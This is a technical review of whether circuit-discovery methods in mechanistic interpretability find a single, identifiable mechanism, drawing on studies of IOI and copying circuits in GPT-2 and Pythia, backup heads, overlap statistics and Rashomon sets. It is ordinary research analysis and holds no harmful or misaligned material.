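The conflict between early and late layers comes partly from comparing very large circuits with very small ones. Circuits with 5,000 or more edges account for 2,692 of the 3,107 "early, distributed" statements. A circuit that large may span most of the model, so the label "early" doesn't necessarily mean that the important computation happens in early layers. But even when Mahale compared circuits of equal size and removed size from the statement, leaving only the layers, the circuits still disagreed 27% of the time.

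Many of the circuits also performed badly. The smallest had an accuracy of about 51%, compared with 50% for guessing between the names, while the largest reached 95%. The 10-edge circuits made up a third of the total but produced about 87% of the disagreements between circuits of equal size. An analyst who checked faithfulness would reject most of them.

One of the four metrics, comprehensiveness, measures how much the behavior suffers when the circuit is removed. A circuit can score well on it without being able to perform the task alone. The rule for discarding specifications rejected only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, compared with 63% for KL divergence, 68% for logit difference and 78% for sufficiency, which tests the circuit by itself. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the surviving specifications, up from 25% of the original set.

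This imbalance also affects the result for a fixed metric. About 77% of the pairs behind the 59% figure used comprehensiveness, so the figure is weak evidence about analysts who all use sufficiency. Some of the metric's apparent influence may also come from its effect on which specifications survived. Requiring circuits to pass a sufficiency test would remove many that fail at the task, but it's unclear whether the remaining circuits would agree more often.

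In the wider literature, even faithful circuits sometimes disagree. The GPT-2 circuits that Méloux and colleagues compared had similar, fairly low error rates, but their overlap with the median circuit ranged from 0.04 to 1.00. The DiscoGP runs described earlier also produced accurate circuits with few edges in common.

### Larger models and features

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* provides the best evidence on larger models. It compared EAP-IG with RelP (relevance patching), which replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves total attribution from one layer to the next. It tested both methods on six tasks and five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt, the researchers selected the highest-scoring 10% of components, then built the circuit from those selected for at least half of the prompts.

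The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, or by 0.16 when the circuits consisted of individual MLP neurons instead of whole components. Two random selections of 10% of the components would overlap by about 0.05, so the methods agreed more than they would by chance. But EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, so changing the method altered the selection more than changing the task did.

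One reason is that EAP-IG relied heavily on MLPs in some models. MLPs made up 93.5% and 98.5% of its circuits in the two Gemma 2 models, and circuits built from the same few dozen MLPs will look alike on any task. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap between the methods. In six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, *CircuitKIT* found that EAP-IG's component-level circuits overlapped by 0.80 to 0.92 across three seeds, although it used different tasks and a different selection rule.

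The nearest comparison at 13 billion parameters uses one method with two prompting styles. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, far too many for ACDC to test one by one. For the task of evaluating logical expressions such as "(not False) and True", they found a circuit of 1,041 edges using prompts with instructions and another of 1,464 edges using prompts with worked examples. The circuits shared 653 edges, about 35% of the distinct edges in the two combined. This comparison does not show what a different method would have found.

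No study comparable to Mahale's seems to exist for a larger model. Mahale has planned a smaller version on Pythia-160m, which is about the same size as GPT-2 small.

There also seem to be no comparable overlap figures for feature-level circuits, whose parts are patterns of activity that researchers extract from inside components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports preliminary evidence that these circuits are not both consistent across prompts and specific to one task. Comparing them across methods would also be difficult, because two analysts who extract different features have no common list of edges.

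## Whether one behavior can have several valid circuits

Two circuits for the same behavior can differ because of sampling noise, because of an error in a method, or because the criteria for a valid circuit allow both. The last case is called non-identifiability, a term from statistics. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions of the analysis allow only one value for it. For example, if an experiment reveals only that two numbers sum to 10, they could be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6. Measuring the sum more precisely wouldn't settle which pair is right, but measuring either number separately would.

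If two methods disagree because of noise, using more prompts would reduce the disagreement. If one method has made an error, such as EAP giving an essential input a score of zero, patching the disputed edges would expose it. Neither step resolves non-identifiability, because both circuits meet every criterion. Adding another criterion might resolve it. For example, in the toy model with two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, completeness rules out each sub-circuit on its own.

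### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. No one can check every circuit in a language model, so they used networks with only a few neurons. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

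They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with everything outside it removed, and 85 circuits made no errors. They then tried to interpret each of these circuits by assigning a logic gate to each neuron. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if any value above 0.5 counts as "true", but an AND gate if the cutoff is 1.5. An interpretation is valid if each neuron's label follows consistently from the labels of the neurons that feed it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 536 each.

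Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry it out. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked that the two outputs still agreed. They tried only two algorithms on this network and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these counts, but the effect leveled off at about four gates.

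These totals overstate the problem. The test data consisted of noisy versions of just four input pairs, so the test was easy to pass. The count of 85 also doesn't require circuits to be minimal, so adding a harmless edge to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. Many of the interpretations are different labels for the same numbers. Still, Méloux and colleagues found that preferring sparser explanations did not single one out.

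They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found the same thing in part of it. The last few layers were small enough to search and contained 3,209 valid circuits. Combining any one of these with all the earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that one working explanation may be enough for predicting or controlling a network, even if other explanations also work. For understanding how the network reaches its answers, they propose stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving a component out.

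### Two IOI circuits with 96 edges in common

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that language models have the same problem. It adds a penalty to DiscoGP, the mask method that sets missing signals to zero and includes a completeness loss. After finding one circuit, R, it trains a second mask with the extra term

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over every edge e in R

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model, l_e is the trainable number for edge e, and σ maps that number to a value between 0 and 1. Training can therefore lower the loss by switching off edges that the first circuit used, as long as the new circuit still performs the task.

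On IOI in GPT-2 small, this gave circuit A with 1,158 edges and circuit B with 1,289. Each chose the right name on every prompt. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 distinct edges in the two circuits combined.

Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 = 46 edges. Together they would contain 2,447 − 46 = 2,401 distinct edges, so their overlap would be 1.9%. The 4.1% overlap is about twice that, although the paper describes it as close to chance.

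A and B are also an extreme case because they have the lowest overlap of any pair. In a separate series of 20 runs with the penalty, the first two circuits shared 213 of 1,654 edges, or 13%, compared with 18.5% for two runs without the penalty. On eight other tasks, mostly about grammar, the paper reports pairs with overlaps of 5% to 11% and accuracies of 91% to 100%.

If we count heads and MLPs instead of edges, A and B overlap by 64%. This is only weak evidence of a common core, because each circuit uses around 70% of the model's components, and random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%.

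The 20 circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. All 20 circuits shared 11 edges, and 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* calls the shared structure negligible. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly share no edges, and about 14,300 edges would appear in at least one. The circuits were therefore concentrated in the same part of the graph, even though training discouraged overlap. The pattern was similar on Pythia-160M, where 20 IOI circuits shared 39 edges but averaged only 80% accuracy.

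A and B also seem unlikely to be independent routes to the answer. When the researchers removed A from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, and removing B had almost the same effect. Removing A takes out only 96 of B's edges, leaving 93% of them in place. If B were a separate route, as C₂ is in the toy model, the model should still have been able to use it without A.

One possible explanation is that both circuits depend on some of the 96 shared edges. Another is that B works only when the rest of the model is turned off, because edges outside B interfere with it. DiscoGP's completeness loss encourages both outcomes, since it favors circuits whose removal reduces the model to chance performance.

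### The three-edge circuit

Even if most edges are replaceable, a small core might be essential. The 11 edges common to the IOI circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* were over 90% accurate on their own. The paper searched them for the smallest set that still worked and found three edges, which form a single path from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output. With everything else set to zero, the model chose the right name 86.7% of the time.

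Head 10.7 is an odd component to find here because it normally makes the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found that it attends to names, as a name mover does, but lowers the logit of the name it attends to.

The three-edge circuit's wiring suggests why it can succeed in isolation. The circuit supplies nothing to the head's query or key, so the head should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once. If each mention lowers that name's logit by 0.1, "John" ends at −0.2 and "Mary" at −0.1, so "Mary" has the higher logit. The circuit would then solve the task by counting names, which is not how the head behaves in the intact model. Recording the head's attention in the isolated circuit would confirm or refute this.

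The researchers also removed the three edges from the full model, leaving all other edges in place.

| Core edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The paper concludes that no single edge is indispensable, and the second row supports that. The third row is harder to explain. Removing any one edge already breaks the path, so removing a second must do further damage through other paths that use the same components. Accuracy also falls well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model tends to choose the wrong name, which suggests that the zeros are pushing it toward that name.

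The three edges together look much closer to essential. Removing them from the circuits found with the penalty reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, and DiscoGP found no circuit with accuracy above 80% when the researchers prohibited all three. DiscoGP did find accurate circuits without these edges once the researchers split IOI by the order of the names, separating sentences like "Mary and John ... John" from sentences like "John and Mary ... John".

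But each half is easier than the full task. In the first kind of sentence, the answer is always the first name mentioned, so a circuit can succeed by favoring that position, without detecting which name is repeated. The split circuits are therefore weak evidence that the model could do the full task without the core.

Some tasks that appear to have several circuits may really be several tasks with one circuit each. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits for variants of the same task, then tested each circuit on the other variants. Each circuit worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in seven neither did.

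### The subset-sum argument

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also offers a mathematical reason to expect many valid circuits. Suppose six edges add 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 to the logit difference, and a circuit may keep any three. There are 20 ways to choose three edges but only 11 possible totals, the whole numbers from 6 to 16, so some choices must have the same total. For example, 1 + 3 + 7 and 2 + 4 + 5 both equal 11, and these two circuits share no edges.

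The number of possible circuits grows extremely fast with the size of the model. The paper argues that near-matches like this are therefore inevitable, and that some will be between circuits with few edges in common. Its theorem relies on four assumptions:

- Components add their signals to the residual stream, ablated signals become zero, and normalization steps can be ignored.
- Each edge contributes the same amount whichever other edges are present, apart from a small error.
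- On every prompt, the full model prefers its answer by at least some margin γ, and keeping only the circuit changes each logit by less than γ/2. The top answer then cannot change.
- There are two sets of edges with low overlap and nearly equal total contributions.

The last assumption already contains most of what a reader would want the theorem to prove. A separate counting argument supports it, but only if there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, so that at least two circuits must give the same outputs. They have to match on every prompt, so the number of possible outputs multiplies with each added prompt. The proof counts one edge per head or MLP, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and about 9 × 10⁴⁶ possible circuits. If the logit difference could take three distinguishable values on each of 100 prompts, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible outputs, which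 is more than the number of circuits, so a match would no longer be guaranteed. With the finer graph of 32,491 edges, the counting argument works for many more prompts.

The argument has another gap, because two circuits can match each other without matching the model. Suppose the six edges in the example lower the logit difference instead of raising it, and a seventh edge contributes +30. The full model's logit difference is 30 − 22 = 8, so it answers correctly. The two three-edge circuits still match each other, at −11, but both give the wrong name. The counting therefore does not support the proof's claim that the matching circuits are also close to the full model.

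The second assumption is doubtful for GPT-2 small, because the contribution of an edge into an OR gate depends on the other input. A linear approximation is also least reliable far from the point where it was made, and a circuit that keeps 3% of the edges is very far from the full model. The theorem makes it plausible that multiple circuits exist, but the evidence that they do comes from the experiments.

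### How much the circuits have to reproduce

Those experiments used a fairly lenient test. A circuit passed on a prompt if it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. If the right name was "Mary", a circuit that gave "Mary" 0.02%, "John" 0.01% and an irrelevant word 90% would pass.

Zero ablation adds to the problem by erasing signals that stay constant across inputs. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answering questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their values with values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons' activity was nearly the same on every question, so the model relied on a constant signal that was not specific to any capital.

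Conmy and colleagues' experiment with shuffled weights suggested that learned masks can also score well on a lenient test without isolating a real mechanism. Running the search for A and B on a shuffled copy of GPT-2 small would show how many accurate, low-overlap circuits the search can produce when there is no mechanism to find.

The Edge Pruning reruns show how much the overlap between circuits depends on what the circuits must match. The lowest overlap between two IOI circuits rose from 0.06 to 0.34 when circuits had to match all the model's next-word probabilities and not just its choice between the names. On the docstring task, it rose from 0.11 to 0.34. The stricter IOI circuits were also larger, but this raises the overlap expected by chance only from 0.005 to 0.008.

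This rise makes sense because fewer circuits meet the stricter standard. A circuit that reproduces all the model's probabilities also reproduces its choice between two names, but the reverse isn't always true. Even under the stricter standard, the least similar circuits differed in about two thirds of their combined edges.

Multiple circuits also appear without zero ablation. In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that require two facts, such as that the hero of *The Lion King* is Simba and that the villain Simba faces is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with ones recorded on a simpler question that asks only for the hero. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the simpler question's answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases,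 two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

Such alternatives were much more common when the model was unsure, appearing in 13 of 15 cases where its preference for the right answer was below 4 logits but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs another test. The experiment also looked at which neurons can change an answer, which is easier than producing the right answer alone. Answers are easier to change when the model's preference is weak, so some redundancy of this kind is expected.

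### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Researchers had found redundancy in language models years earlier, in the backup name mover heads that take over when the three main name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues identified eight backup heads, only four of which closely resemble the main ones. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names, one favors the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

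Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally reduce the logit of the leading answer, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

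Some compensation comes from rescaling rather than from a backup component. Before computing the logits, a transformer rescales the residual stream according to its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. If the answer's logit is 15, amplifying it by 2% adds 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, estimate that this may account for about 30% of the compensation they measured. They also found that compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next.

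*All Circuits Lead to Rome* distinguishes its circuits from backup heads, which are largely inactive until an ablation disables the main heads. It describes its circuits as "already present and active during standard model operation". If so, redundancy would be part of how the model normally works and not just a response to ablation.

The experiments do not establish that B is active when A is intact. To run B alone, the researchers set every other signal in the model to zero, including nearly all of A. That is a much larger ablation than removing three heads, and it could trigger backup behavior. We would expect B to reach perfect accuracy in this test whether it was active all along or dormant whenever A is intact.

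Examining the components of an intact model one at a time may not settle the matter either. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a fully dormant backup can have the same activity, the same gradient and the same zero effect when ablated alone as an irrelevant component, and that the two differ only once the main components are removed. On IOI, ablating the three name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual ablations.

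The line between dormant and active may itself be blurred. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength of a main component's signal gradually instead of removing it. They describe the contribution of a later component as

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a neutral one, and −1 for the signal that goes with the opposite answer. Suppose own = 1 and γ = −3. The later component then contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is neutral and 4 when it is reversed. It seems to come to the rescue, but it follows the same rule throughout. It was opposing the main component all along, and the ablation took away what it was opposing.

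In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed this rule, all with a negative γ. Calling these seven heads "dormant backups" is misleading because they already affect the output before any ablation. The other three did not clearly fit the rule, so it may not cover every case of compensation.

### Testing whether the model uses a circuit

High accuracy in isolation shows that a circuit can do the task. To check whether the model uses it, a researcher could first compare the signals on the circuit's edges when the circuit runs alone with those in a normal run. If they differ greatly, the isolated circuit is doing a different computation. The three-edge circuit would probably fail this test, because head 10.7 favors the right name when the circuit runs alone but opposes it in the intact model.

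A second test is to replace the circuit's signals with those from a matched prompt that has the other name as its answer. If the model uses the circuit, its answer should shift towards that name. This test is more informative than deleting the circuit and measuring the drop in accuracy. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, deleting one task's component-level circuit damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as deleting the unrelated task's own circuit did. So a drop in accuracy may just mean that the circuit contains parts the model needs for almost everything.

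To compare two candidate circuits, A and B, a researcher should also swap the signals on the edges found only in A, on those found only in B, and on both sets at once. If each swap has an effect alone and the effects add up when both sets are swapped, both circuits contribute to the normal answer. If neither swap has much effect alone but swapping both sets changes the answer, each circuit can replace the other. That result doesn't show whether B was already supplying the answer or only began to do so when A failed.

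Freezing B can distinguish these cases. The researcher holds B's outputs at their values from the normal run while swapping A's signals. If B was already supplying the answer, it still does, and swapping A has little effect. If B has to change its output to compensate, freezing prevents that, and the model's performance falls. *Conditional Co-Ablation* froze the IOI backup heads it had identified and ablated the main name movers. The logit difference fell sharply, so the backups had been compensating by changing their outputs.

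## Whether different edges mean different mechanisms

Two circuits can have the same edges, give the same answer on each prompt, or compute their answers in the same way. One kind of match doesn't guarantee another, so each needs its own test.

| What the circuits share | Test | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | Jaccard overlap | Whether the shared edges are the ones that matter |
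| Answers | Transfer (run each circuit on the other's prompts) or per-example agreement (compare their answers prompt by prompt) | Whether they reach those answers in the same way |
| Internal computation | Interchange (swap a signal between two prompts and predict the new answer) | Whether they also match at stages nobody tested |

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that interchange interventions are also called activation patching. Here, though, researchers first predict what the model should answer after the swap. For example, the standard account of IOI is that certain heads send signals that make the name movers avoid the repeated name. Suppose a researcher runs the model on a prompt that repeats "John" but inserts these heads' signals from a prompt that repeats "Mary". If the account is right, the answer should change from "Mary" to "John". Two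 circuits that respond the same way to such swaps at several stages probably do the same computation.

Swaps close to the output are much less informative. A name mover's output already carries the chosen name, so swapping it works however the model made the choice. *Circuit Condensation* reports both kinds of swap in three versions of GPT-2, one of them retrained to concentrate the behavior in a smaller circuit. Swapping the name movers' outputs gave the predicted answer at least 98.5% of the time in every version, while swapping the signals from the earlier heads gave it between 64.5% and 93.0% of the time.

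Matching answers are also weak evidence that networks compute them the same way. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in random seed in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. All ten were 91–99% accurate on IOI. They then looked for the smallest set of heads whose swapped outputs would switch the answer on more than 90% of prompts. Two runs needed one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the tenth, the smallest set they found had five. These are separate networks, so the result does not show that any one of them contains several mechanisms.

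### Overlap and transfer

Hanna and colleagues tested how well the overlap between two tasks' circuits predicts whether one circuit works on the other task. They took one circuit for each of nine tasks in GPT-2 small, all with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, and ran every circuit on every other task. Circuits tended to be more faithful on another task when they overlapped more with that task's own circuit, with a correlation of 0.86 for component overlap and 0.83 for edge overlap.

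The correlation is of limited use because overlap predicts little about whether circuits will work on each other's tasks, unless they are identical or share almost nothing. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. The circuits for two variants of the year-comparison task, one using prices and the other a sequence of numbers, had a similar overlap of 0.64 but transferred well in both directions.

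Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict a transfer that works in only one direction. The category circuit was much larger than the others, which made it more likely to contain what another task needs. Edges also differ in importance, so Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting them by their scores when comparing circuits. Researchers would need to publish those scores.

### 75 circuits for copying a word

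Bayat Makou and colleagues applied all three kinds of test to the circuits that ACDC found in five Pythia models for their copying task, in which the model continues a repeated sequence of words. In four conditions, the words in a prompt were about equally common in the models' training data, with a different frequency band for each condition. A fifth condition mixed frequencies as a control. They drew three separate samples of prompts for each condition, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total.

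Circuits had different edges even when they came from the same band. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, the average overlap was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within a band. Frequency had a statistically reliable effect on which edges ACDC chose, but it was small compared with the variation between samples.

The circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. In the four larger models, average accuracy was 88–96% on a circuit's own band and 86–95% on the others. The exception was in Pythia-1.4b, where circuits found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits.

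They also looked for a core of edges shared across conditions. The edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions recovered only 67% of the full circuits' accuracy in Pythia-160m and 14% in Pythia-1.4b. The edges selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. A particular circuit may lack some edges in this larger core, since an edge needed to appear in only three conditions. The result therefore shows that one circuit can work for every band, but not that each of the 75 circuits contains it.

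The heads in the core are better evidence of a shared mechanism. Earlier research found that transformers copy sequences in two steps. First, some heads record which word came before each word. Then other heads, called induction heads, use that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Between 85% and 100% of this mechanism lay in the strict core common to all five conditions.

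The interchange test is weaker evidence than it first appears. Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the end of one prompt with the stream from a prompt in another band. In models above 70 million parameters, the answer followed the inserted stream at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one. But these figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was late in every model. By then the stream may already carry the answer, as a name mover's output does in IOI. They also ran the test on the full model, so it compares how the model handles different words, not how two circuits work.

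To check that their test would not always find a match, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case where the mechanisms differed. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged only copying, and ablating the MLPs in those same layers damaged only the memorized answers.

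ACDC then found circuits for each rule in these six models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly between samples. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect a difference as large as this one, where one rule depends on attention and the other on MLPs. Two mechanisms that use many of the same heads would be harder to distinguish.

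The main result also held on a second task, choosing between "is" and "are". Another 75 circuits differed in their edges but transferred broadly across frequency bands. This time the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the imbalance in transfer reversed in four of the five models. This is consistent with circuit size having caused the earlier imbalance.

### Keeping components instead of edges

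Many studies would miss these structural differences because they evaluate circuits by component. If a circuit includes even one edge out of a component, these studies leave all of that component's outgoing edges intact. Suppose one circuit keeps the edge from head A to head B, and another keeps the edge from head A to head C. Evaluation by component leaves both edges intact in both circuits, so the circuits get the same score.

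Bayat Makou and colleagues found that evaluating the strict core by component rather than by edge raised its accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. A core that fails with only its own edges can therefore look almost complete when evaluated by component. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) makes the related point that a list of components cannot distinguish circuits that connect the same components differently.

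### Agreement on individual prompts

Mahale measured how often IOI circuits from thousands of analytic specifications agree on individual prompts. Two circuits agree on a prompt if both answer it correctly or both answer it incorrectly. On average, pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts.

Much of this agreement would occur by chance. Suppose two circuits are each 70% accurate and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of prompts and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they will agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond that level:

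kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these circuits agreed on 79% of prompts, kappa would be (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

Mahale's circuits had a raw agreement of 60.3% and a kappa of 0.015. These figures imply chance agreement of about 59.7%, so the circuits exceeded it by only 0.6 percentage points. Raw agreement rose from 52% to 92% as the circuits grew, but their accuracy also rose, from 51% to 95%. At 95% accuracy, chance agreement is already about 91%. Kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size.

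Mahale presents this as a reply to Bayat Makou and colleagues, arguing that if discovery methods picked one of many equivalent circuits, those circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts.

That argument is weak for both the smallest and the largest circuits. The smallest circuits perform at about chance, so they can't share a mechanism for doing the task. The largest circuits perform the task well, but their kappa then depends on a small number of errors. GPT-2 small gets over 99% of IOI prompts right, so nearly all of a circuit's errors come from removing the rest of the model. Two circuits could contain the same mechanism but lack different supporting edges and fail on a different 5% of prompts, which would put their kappa close to zero. If both circuits are right on every prompt, as the low-overlap IOI circuits were, kappa is 0/0 and therefore undefined.

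Mahale's random seed determined which prompts each specification used, and Mahale does not state whether all circuits were compared on the same prompts. With five seeds, roughly four fifths of the pairs of circuits would come from different seeds. If the comparison matched prompts by their position in each sample, most pairs would have a kappa near zero whatever the circuits computed. Reporting kappa separately for pairs with the same seed would show whether this happened.

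### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies' results on per-example agreement are closer than their conclusions suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts in the four larger models. But circuits with average accuracies of 88–96% would agree on 79–92% of prompts by chance, so this agreement is little evidence that they succeed on the same prompts, and kappa could be low in both studies. The main evidence that the circuits are interchangeable is transfer and the shared core.

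The studies also compared very different sets of circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method, ablation and metric fixed and varied the words. In the four larger models, every circuit retained at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale varied the method, ablation and metric, among other settings, and kept many circuits that could not do the task. Even if working circuits from one method are interchangeable, circuits from other methods, or circuits that don't work, may not be. Results from a pool of mostly poor circuits also can't refute the claim that working circuits from one method are interchangeable.

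A better comparison would include only accurate circuits from several methods and record the margin by which each one scores the right answer above the alternatives on every prompt. These margins vary even when the circuits answer correctly. If two circuits share a mechanism, their margins should usually be large on the same prompts. Researchers could then swap an intermediate signal, such as the record of preceding words that induction heads use, and check whether both circuits' answers change as predicted.

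### One dataset, several mechanisms

A single circuit can also contain several mechanisms, which is the reverse of the possibility discussed so far, that different circuits share one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates this with a dataset that mixes two tasks, addition and entity binding (recalling which object is in which box). The researchers used EAP-IG to find circuits with 5% of the edges in the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

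| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed dataset worked on both tasks, although neither single-task circuit worked on the other task. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed-dataset circuit seems to be two circuits joined together, and a researcher who looked only at its faithfulness would have no reason to suspect this.

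A dataset for one task can be a mixture too. When Qwen2.5-7B had eight objects to remember, the circuit it used to recall the first had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but only 0.27 on the eighth. Circuits for neighboring positions had overlaps of 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the first and eighth. All of these circuits were the same size, so size cannot explain the failure to transfer. Across a wider set of 136 pairs of task variants, overlap was again a poor predictor of whether circuits transferred. Median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did.

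Discovery methods can also disagree when a model uses different mechanisms on different prompts. Attribution methods average each edge's score over all the prompts, so an edge that matters a lot in a tenth of them may fall just below the cutoff. Another method, or the same method with a different mix of prompts, might keep it.

Even within IOI, the mechanism appears to vary between prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Its method, ACC++, identifies the signals that made each attention head attend where it did, using a single run of the model and no patching. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups depending on whether the answer was the first or second name in the sentence. In Pythia-160M, they fell into a larger number of small groups depending on wording, such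 as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

Head 9.9, one of the name movers, appeared in both of GPT-2 small's groups but received very different signals in each. When the answer was the second name, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that an automated system labeled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 9.9 then attended to the marked name. When the answer was the first name, head 9.9 lacked this cue and relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A comparison of components would count head 9.9 as shared and miss the difference in its inputs.

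A language model wrote these labels, and Franco and colleagues describe such interpretations as suggestive. The grouping comes from the edges and signals, so it does not depend on the labels. However, the researchers did not test whether a circuit from one group works on the other group's prompts, so the two groups may be variations on one mechanism, as the copying circuits seem to be. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formalizes this possibility by grouping all circuits that share one higher-level interpretation. Whether two IOI circuits belong together depends on how detailed that interpretation is. Both groups fit "attend to the name that is not repeated", but only one fits the more detailed "attend to the second item in a pair".

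*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* proposes looking for mixtures before searching for a circuit. Its method scores every edge for each prompt, groups prompts with similar scores, and then finds a circuit for each group. In GPT-2 small, it separated IOI prompts from sequence-copying prompts without labels. It also largely separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, four of which came from IOI. But the resulting circuits clearly succeeded on different prompts in only four of those seven cases, and dividing the prompts at random produced a boundary between the circuits' successes in two. For variants whose circuits transferred in one or both directions, the groups were not consistently better than random ones.

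## What Rashomon sets and underspecification add

Statisticians faced a similar problem long before circuit discovery existed. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) pointed out that many different equations can fit the same data about equally well. This is called the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If a researcher wants the best equation that uses five of 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations may have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman gave an example of three such equations in which only one variable appeared more than once. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

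### The range of a variable's importance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed studying all the good models together instead of picking one. They define the Rashomon set as

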